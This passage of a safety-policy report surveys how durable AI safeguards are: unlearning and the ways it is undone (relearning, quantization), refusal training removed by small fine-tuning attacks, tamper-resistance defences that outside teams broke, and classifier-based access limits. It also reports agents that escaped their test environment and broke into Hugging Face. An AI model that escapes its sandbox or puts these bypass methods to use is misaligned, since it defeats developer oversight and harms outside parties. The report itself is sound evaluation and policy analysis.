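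A control experiment used invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so the procedure itself reveals few answers. In another run, the researchers taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Two of the three unlearning methods seemed to work, with recovery below 35 per cent, but RMU still failed. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so tests that teach a model artificial facts and then unlearn them may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

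High recovery on this test shows that the knowledge was hidden, but low recovery doesn't prove that it is gone, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger say that it can't assess the unlearning of a skill such as coding, because practising one half of a skill improves the other half. Much of the danger in cybersecurity comes from such skills.

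### Why small changes are easy to undo

A model can regain unlearned knowledge without further training if its weights are quantized, meaning rounded to a small number of possible values. People often do this to save memory when they run models on modest hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that try to preserve other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits, or 16 possible values.

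Compression can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the weights so little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, for example, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 in both cases. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities. The step sizes in common unlearning benchmarks are at most a thirtieth of the one used to pretrain Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues got more lasting results by taking larger steps only in the parts of the network most involved, but the outcome depended heavily on the exact settings.

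A model may store weapons knowledge differently from news and novels, so this result may not carry over to it. The result still matters for open-weight models, because ordinary users routinely compress them and could remove the safeguard by accident. The developer of a closed model decides whether to compress it and can test the compressed version first.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before unlearning, after it, and after brief relearning. They found that a model's scores can collapse while its internal activity remains largely intact, because a small change near the output is enough to spoil the answers. In one set of experiments, they made a model with 6 billion weights unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9 per cent to as low as 58 per cent, depending on the method. For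 two of the methods, a single pass of fine-tuning on the same material brought it back to about 77 per cent. The attacker in this test has the forgotten text, so part of the gain could be new learning, but fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored performance more slowly.

Xu and colleagues call forgetting "reversible" if relearning undoes it. In this report's terms, such forgetting is not durable. They also ask whether unlearning damages the model's other abilities. Unlearning aggressively, up to a hundred times in succession, can easily cause lasting damage to all of the model's abilities. A developer wants the model to forget the target permanently and keep its other abilities, and the researchers found only one case that seemed to achieve this.

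### Training a new model from the unlearned one

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes a capability if the model ends up behaving just like one that never learned it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model on text in both languages to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

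This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the exact standard to behaviour alone, because a model can meet the standard in its behaviour and still have a hidden capability that is easy to recover.

The experiment also suggested a remedy. A model trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation, and developers commonly use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning first and distilling afterwards, so that the student learns to do what the teacher still does without acquiring the capabilities hidden in the teacher's weights.

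They tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. A student's robustness also depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher could do only 62 per cent of the additions and subtractions that unlearning was supposed to preserve, compared with 80 per cent for the best method, and the RMU student was less robust.

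Training a student from random weights means paying for another full training run. To reduce the cost, the researchers start from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α (unrelated to the α in RMU) sets how much of the old model to destroy. The student is the unlearned model when α is 0 and starts from scratch when both α and β are 1. Higher values of α made relearning harder but increased the computation needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as training from scratch on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

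Even with a saving of 20 to 40 per cent, the method is still enormously expensive for a leading model, and far more expensive than RMU. But it requires less labelling than filtering, because the developer needs to label only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, while a filter has to check every document. A developer who was going to distil the model anyway also pays little extra to unlearn it first.

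The evidence from a real model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Relearning became harder in every configuration, but the general exam score fell by almost 5 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The researchers blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much longer run.

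Researchers were still proposing new unlearning methods in 2026, such as *TULIP*, which targets layers chosen separately for each input. A method's first results deserve caution because outsiders tend to find attacks that the inventors missed. Casper and colleagues observe that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outside teams.

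### Could a model rebuild what it lost?

Barez and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both argue that even if a method removed everything in the forget set, the model might still be dangerous, because it could reconstruct the capability from harmless knowledge.

Li and colleagues take a more hopeful view in WMDP. They reason that a cyberweapon needs several components, so a model that lacks knowledge of some of them is less useful to an attacker. Both views can be right for different models, because a strong model may work out missing knowledge that a weak one cannot. If so, unlearning particular facts will become less effective as models reason better, and a low score on a test of facts will be weaker evidence about how dangerous a model is.

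Barez and colleagues also object that legitimate users lose capabilities, and RMU's effect on virology shows that this loss can be large. They add that unlearning may interfere with other safeguards, and that combining several safety methods may weaken a model more than each would alone. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because privacy requests concern specific, identifiable data.

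### Where hiding may be enough

Supporters of unlearning can accept most of these results and still recommend it for closed models. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that keeps the weights and unlearns the model just before deploying it. If customers can fine-tune the model through the company's service, the company can apply unlearning again before they use the result. Attacks that require the weights then matter only if someone steals the weights. A user who tricks the model into ignoring its refusal training would still get nonsense about the unlearned subject.

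Deeb and Roger agree that safety does not strictly require full removal, because knowledge that nobody can reach in practice does no harm. But they object that it is hard to verify that nobody can reach it. Testers can try only some of the possible prompts, and RMU had resisted the automated attacks before people defeated it by hand.

RMU also takes little enough compute to be repeated. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when a user supplied the missing text in the prompt, and RMU may too, since it disrupts the model's activity in a similar way.

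Li and colleagues suggest limiting the harm to legitimate users by letting approved researchers use the original model, which the company must then protect from theft.

The case for unlearning is much weaker for open weights. Unlearning stops people from misusing a published model exactly as they downloaded it, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent relearning. Fully distilling the model might prevent relearning, if the results from small models hold for large ones.

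### What a developer may claim

Suppose the company behind Alder, the imaginary model with dangerous biological abilities, applies RMU and Alder's score on hazardous biology questions falls to 27 per cent. The company can say that Alder no longer answers these questions correctly when asked in this form, but it can't yet say that the knowledge is gone or that Alder is safe.

Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who proposes such a method state whether it is meant to remove knowledge or to make it harder to reach. A claim of removal should be tested with attacks that try to recover the knowledge, and the tests should use knowledge from pretraining. If the company fine-tunes Alder on some of the unlearned facts and the others don't return, it can report that an attack of that size, with that data, found no hidden knowledge. The report should give the amount of fine-tuning and the range of settings,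 because a weak attack can fail even when the knowledge is still there.

To go further and claim removal, the company would need to show that Alder relearns the subject as slowly as a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because their models were small enough to train twice. Alder's developer would have to train a second version from scratch on filtered data, and would then have little reason to release the unlearned Alder instead. For the largest models, the best evidence of removal is therefore available only to a company that has already trained the filtered alternative. Without that evidence, "capability suppression", the term Yoon and colleagues prefer for most safety work of this kind, is the more accurate description.

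Any such claim covers only the version the company tested. If the company later compresses Alder to save money or fine-tunes it for a customer, it has to run the tests again.

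## How durable is fine-tuning a model to refuse?

A developer who can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model can train the model not to use it. Refusal training is quick and cheap, and it keeps the model's abilities available to people with good reasons to ask. But it lasts only while the developer controls the weights. Anyone with a copy of them can train the refusals away with a few dozen examples, and defences against this have mostly failed when other teams tested them. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI therefore assumed attackers would remove the refusals and measured how dangerous the model would be without them.

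### Teaching a model to decline

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe refusal training as the industry's main protection against misuse in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It usually has two parts. First, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model tends to refuse such requests. Then the model answers many more requests, people or another model rate the answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The developer also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model learns which requests to refuse and which to answer.

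Fine-tuning a model to refuse is usually the easiest measure to try first. Developers fine-tune their models before deployment anyway, so adding refusals requires no new pretraining run. They can later adjust what the model refuses by changing the training examples, or go back to the earlier weights if they kept a copy.

However, the line is hard to place. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, describes training two small models to refuse, using prompts written to trick them. In the larger model, with 8 billion weights, the share of such prompts that worked fell from 11.5 per cent to between 2 and 3 per cent. But the model also began to refuse 74 to 84 per cent of harmless requests worded like attacks, up from about a fifth. The smaller model refused more than 90 per cent of them. A control run showed that the amount of computation did not explain the rise, so the training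 examples caused it. A developer can get a very low rate of dangerous answers this way and still have a model that many scientists would find useless.

### The capability underneath

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as they did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the model a test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then rewarded a near-final version for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks, such as a graduate-level science exam, held up.

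Other teams have removed refusals with far less effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of the best-known early experiments, done in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now old. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples for a similar attack.

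Newer models are no harder to change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with extra defences. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing each answer was. For every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. The limit excludes attacks that can make a model agree to everything but leave it with little knowledge. Without it, one model's exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

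All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples, though the researchers tried 30 settings for that attack to find the best one. Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model to answer harmful requests in general, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and refusal training had only suppressed it.

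Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened the refusals, but less. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. Refusals, like circuit breaking, can therefore be weakened by accident.

### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first prominent attempt to train a model so that these attacks no longer work. The method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training.

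They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, software makes a temporary copy and attacks it with 64 steps of fine-tuning. It then measures how far the attack succeeded, works out which adjustments would have made the attacked copy safer, and applies them to the original model. The next round starts from the adjusted model. The training minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

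Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_tamper is high when the attack has restored the dangerous behaviour, and L_retain is high when the model has got worse at harmless tasks. The two λ values set the balance between the two terms.

The choice of L_tamper was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to maximize the attacker's training error, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words when it reads dangerous text.

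Their main experiment concerned knowledge rather than refusals. They attacked the protected models in up to 26 ways, with 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. On the WMDP biology questions described earlier, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model scored as follows, in per cent:

| Safeguard | General exam | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
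| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR resisted most of the attacks that undid RMU, at a cost of more than 12 points on the general exam.

TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The gain in resistance is small given that loss. Qi's group called it marginal and tested only the version of TAR that restricts knowledge.

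### Outside tests

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled, and ran each attack five times. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of only about 45 per cent. Each attack's best run, which is the one an attacker would keep, now brought the score above 60 per cent, close to that of the unprotected model.

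The defence seemed to depend on making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Once Qi and colleagues had seen this, they could reliably defeat the defence with a modest change of settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their measure of success partly to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but they had not fully succeeded.

Fine-tuning on the harmless biology texts that TAR was supposed to preserve also restored most of the forbidden knowledge, so TAR, like circuit breaking, had only suppressed it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour in a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Qi and colleagues accept that some of these defences may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to state what a defence can withstand, just as a safe may be rated to resist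 an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

They also object to judging a defence by its average result over many attacks. A deliberate attacker needs only one method that works, though an average is reasonable for estimating how often ordinary users will break a safeguard by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute largely broke TAR.

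Later defences have done little better. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them, including TAR, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Their version of TAR lowered the average score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. Two defences damaged the Llama models so badly that they could barely answer exam questions, yet most of the harmful behaviour still came back.

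Booster, which also simulates attacks during training, gave the best result in these tests. It penalises the model if a small harmful adjustment would make harmful answers much easier to learn. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that Booster can fail if its settings are wrong. Hossain's group tuned the settings carefully and then used a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. On one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On another, the score was still 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, no version they tuned brought the score below 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful against accidents, or against a customer who hides a little harmful text in a large harmless dataset, but not against someone who has the weights and can train them freely.

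*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes training models against larger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken as an attacker keeps training the model.

Even if a defense greatly increases the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo it, the attack might not cost much. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An undated forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, and adds that nobody has rigorously studied how such costs grow with model size. Unlike an attacker on a filtered model, someone removing refusals doesn't have to collect the science that was filtered out.

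### OpenAI attacks its own model

When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b, it assumed that refusals were weak protection and asked how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and good technical staff, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then attacked the model themselves, using the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

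Besides removing the refusals, they trained one version in biology and another in cybersecurity. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on expert questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions, each of which needed its own comparison. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", the level in OpenAI's safety policy at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. To answer it, the researchers compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. The second was whether the release would add much to what people could already download, so they compared the model with three open-weight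 models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the attacked model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts on the test where the released version had scored zero. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. On outside tests, it was about equal to o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser. Overall, it was the most capable open-weight model in biology, but by a small margin.

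In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. Neither it nor o3 completed a whole attack in simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach the High level in either field. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited that review to matters such as better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and to changes it could make within 14 working days. The company released the weights in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision.

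This was a much better basis for an irreversible decision than a count of refusals, but it is an estimate of the worst case, not an upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They didn't attack the other open-weight models, so those may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests, and gpt-oss would then add less to the risk. Attackers can also use methods invented after August 2025 on the same weights.

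Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of the comparison with other open models. If each developer shows only that its release is slightly more capable than the last, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous open-weight model. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### Who is allowed to fine-tune

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) contains an objection to treating the removal of safeguards as a problem of open weights. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers used such a service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. On this view, limits on publishing weights do not fix the underlying weakness.

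The weakness is the same, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service has options that it loses once the weights are public. It can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model, repair it or refuse to run it, and stop offering the service. These checks are imperfect, since attackers can disguise harmful training data so that filters miss it, but the company keeps the weights and can respond when it discovers an attack.

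This suggests that the rank of refusal training should depend on whether the model is closed. For a closed model, it is a sensible early measure. The developer can apply it quickly and adjust it when the model refuses too much, and the filters around the model can catch some of what it misses. Its low durability matters less because almost nobody outside the company can change the weights without supervision.

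For an open-weight model, refusal training deters casual misuse of the version people download. It should be treated as almost no protection against a determined attacker, so it can't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it. The developer would have to keep the dangerous capability out of the model or withhold the weights. Few developers publish the tests needed to make that choice. Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

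## How much risk does restricting access remove?

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can leave a dangerous capability in place and control who can use it. Such restrictions are usually quick to impose and easy to lift, and people with good reasons to use the capability can keep using it. In Anthropic's published tests, filters stopped most attempts at misuse while refusing few ordinary requests. But restrictions apply only to use through the developer's own service. They don't stop a thief who copies the weights, and they often don't cover the developer's own staff and experiments. Nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from use through the service, theft and internal use, so there is no single figure for how much risk restricting access removes.

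### From usage rules to internal use

Access restrictions range from a contract clause to withholding a model from all customers. Developers rarely say how long each one takes to put in place, so the times below are estimates based on how the measures work.

| Restriction | What it stops | How fast a developer can impose or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Misuse by customers who obey the terms | Within a day |
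| Account checks | Anonymous users and accounts with a suspicious history | At once for a single account; weeks to build the system |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Most dangerous exchanges, whoever starts them | Weeks or months to build; minutes to adjust or switch off |
| Routing to a weaker model | Use of the stronger model on dangerous subjects | Quickly, once the classifiers exist |
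| Vetted-user programme | Use by anyone outside an approved group | At once to close; slow to open, because someone must check each applicant |
| Staged release | Use by groups not yet admitted | At once before launch; weeks or months to lift |
| Internal use only | All use by customers | At once to impose; as long as a launch takes to lift |

Usage rules cost almost nothing but stop only people who are willing to obey them. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers meant to enforce part of this ban. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

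Account checks let a developer treat customers differently according to risk. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts the company rates as higher-risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An attacker can still borrow an identity or take over a trusted account, so these checks make misuse harder but don't rule it out.

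In a vetted-user programme, the developer blocks a function by default and makes exceptions for approved users. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused some legitimate jobs, such as testing a live system for weaknesses. OpenAI therefore trained a separate version that refuses less and offered it through Daybreak Red. Removing refusals that are in the weights takes another round of training, whereas a developer can lift a filter for one customer in moments.

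In a staged release, the developer gives one group after another access to the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April 2026, spent the next two months improving its filters, and then released a model of the same class to the public.

A developer can also change access restrictions quickly, and they are easier to reverse than any measure that changes the weights. Anthropic revised one of Fable 5's new safeguards two days after launch. A day later, it suspended the model after a US government order mentioned in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It has since restored the model.

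### How a classifier judges a conversation

Classifiers provide most of the protection in a public release, and Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of them. Its method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

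*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train the classifiers. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every item on the list. Software then translates and rewords them, and adds known tricks for getting past safeguards. The developer fine-tunes language models on the results to create the classifiers. One classifier reads the customer's request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To deal with a new threat, the developer rewrites the list and generates new examples.

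The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use.

In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

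The prototype went through thousands of hours of human testing, but it refused far too many harmless requests to be a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version aimed at chemical weapons. In an automated test with attacks not seen in training, the model refused more than 95 per cent of them with classifiers and 14 per cent without. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent. These increases are tolerable, but they were measured on a different system from the one that went through the human testing, so the experiments don't establish that one system had both advantages.

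### A cheaper successor

The original classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss a harmful answer written in code words that only the request explains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads both together. Disguises of this kind also tend to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, but only 49 per cent under one disguise and 32.3 per cent under another. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that lower the score less.

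Reading everything together cost half as much again as the old system. The researchers cut the cost with a probe that reads the activations the main model has already calculated. It checks every exchange at almost no expense and passes the doubtful ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. For those, the system combines the two judgments:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

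*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, credits the idea of running a check that uses little compute before one that uses more to a 2001 method for finding objects in images.

The researchers paid people to attack each version by trying to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

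| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first (final version) | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours on the final version and achieved one serious breach. At the old system's rate they would have achieved three or four. Luck may explain part of that difference, as may changes to the questions and rewards between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent reported for the old system in 2025, but their own copy of that system had a refusal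 rate of only 0.073 per cent.

Testers have still found ways through classifiers like these when they had enough time, skill and automated tools.

A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of attacks removes less than 95 per cent of the risk, because an attacker can try again. But each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account. Classifiers therefore work much better with account checks than alone, and an attacker with one account is less likely to succeed than one who can open hundreds. Most of these results come from the company that sells the models, although it paid outsiders to carry out the attacks.

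### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of approved organisations. They have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has chosen to use the weaker model instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions include a switch to the weaker model.

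The cybersecurity filters work almost every time against someone who makes no effort to get around them. When Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known faults in a browser component into working attacks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. With the filters off, the same model produced a complete attack in 88.4 per cent of trials on a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8 per cent. Routing customers to an older model, here Opus 4.8, can therefore remove much of the risk that a new model adds, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the older model.

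Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't claim they are perfect. It wants any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that the company can detect it before people use it widely. Qi and colleagues asked developers to make similar statements about how durable fine-tuning defences are.

In biology, Anthropic accepted far more false alarms. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusts such a narrow filter, partly because models can now do more of the scientific work themselves. For example, the new model was better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sends most biology and chemistry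 questions to Opus 4.8. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of diverted questions sometimes comically broad. Better classifiers would help only partly, because many of the diverted questions are about the subject Anthropic has decided to restrict.

### Keeping the capability for defenders

A defender with hacking skills can find and repair a program's faults, which protects everyone who uses it. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for defenders of critical software, get Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cybersecurity filters still on. Each group would get the ability its work requires. A developer who had used unlearning to remove the dangerous subjects from a model would have to keep a second set of weights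 to do the same.

Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as its *System Card* for those models (2026) explains.

OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", a level in its safety policy. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown faults in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public version, released on 3 September, would review code for security problems but would not create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the strongest functions first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through Daybreak Blue. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a comparable scheme at Google.

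OpenAI relies on training as well as filters. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests written to get past safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including security work and long-running tasks unrelated to security.

The developer has a good deal of power because it decides who counts as a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the company has a commercial reason to admit more customers despite the safety reason to admit few. Each new member also brings staff and passwords that the developer doesn't control. The news site VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that reportedly gained access to a restricted Anthropic model within days of its launch.

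### What remains inside the company

All of these limits leave the capability in the weights, so a thief who copies the weights escapes the filters and can cheaply train away the refusals. Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are currently making this a priority. The overall risk depends heavily on whether that belief is correct, which outsiders have little means of checking.

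OpenAI has tightened the isolation of Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A stolen checkpoint is useless without the key. But a company normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the machines running it, or an employee who works on those machines, may still be able to reach the weights.

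A rival can also obtain part of a capability without access to the weights, by training another model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to do this with Claude and worries that the resulting models could reach the public without safeguards.

Restricting customers' access also leaves the risk from the developer's own experiments, because testers often have to switch the filters off to find out what a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model through a hacking test without the classifiers that protect its public service (OpenAI, 2026). AI agents running on these models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to pass the test. Redwood Research counted about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI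 had never offered the research model to customers, so limits on customers could not have prevented this.

A developer can also restrict its own use of a model, but it has to do so differently, such as by blocking the model's internet access or limiting which employees may run it. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and removed its researchers' access to it. It also stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It reports that the restrictions greatly disrupted and delayed its research.

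### When the weights are public

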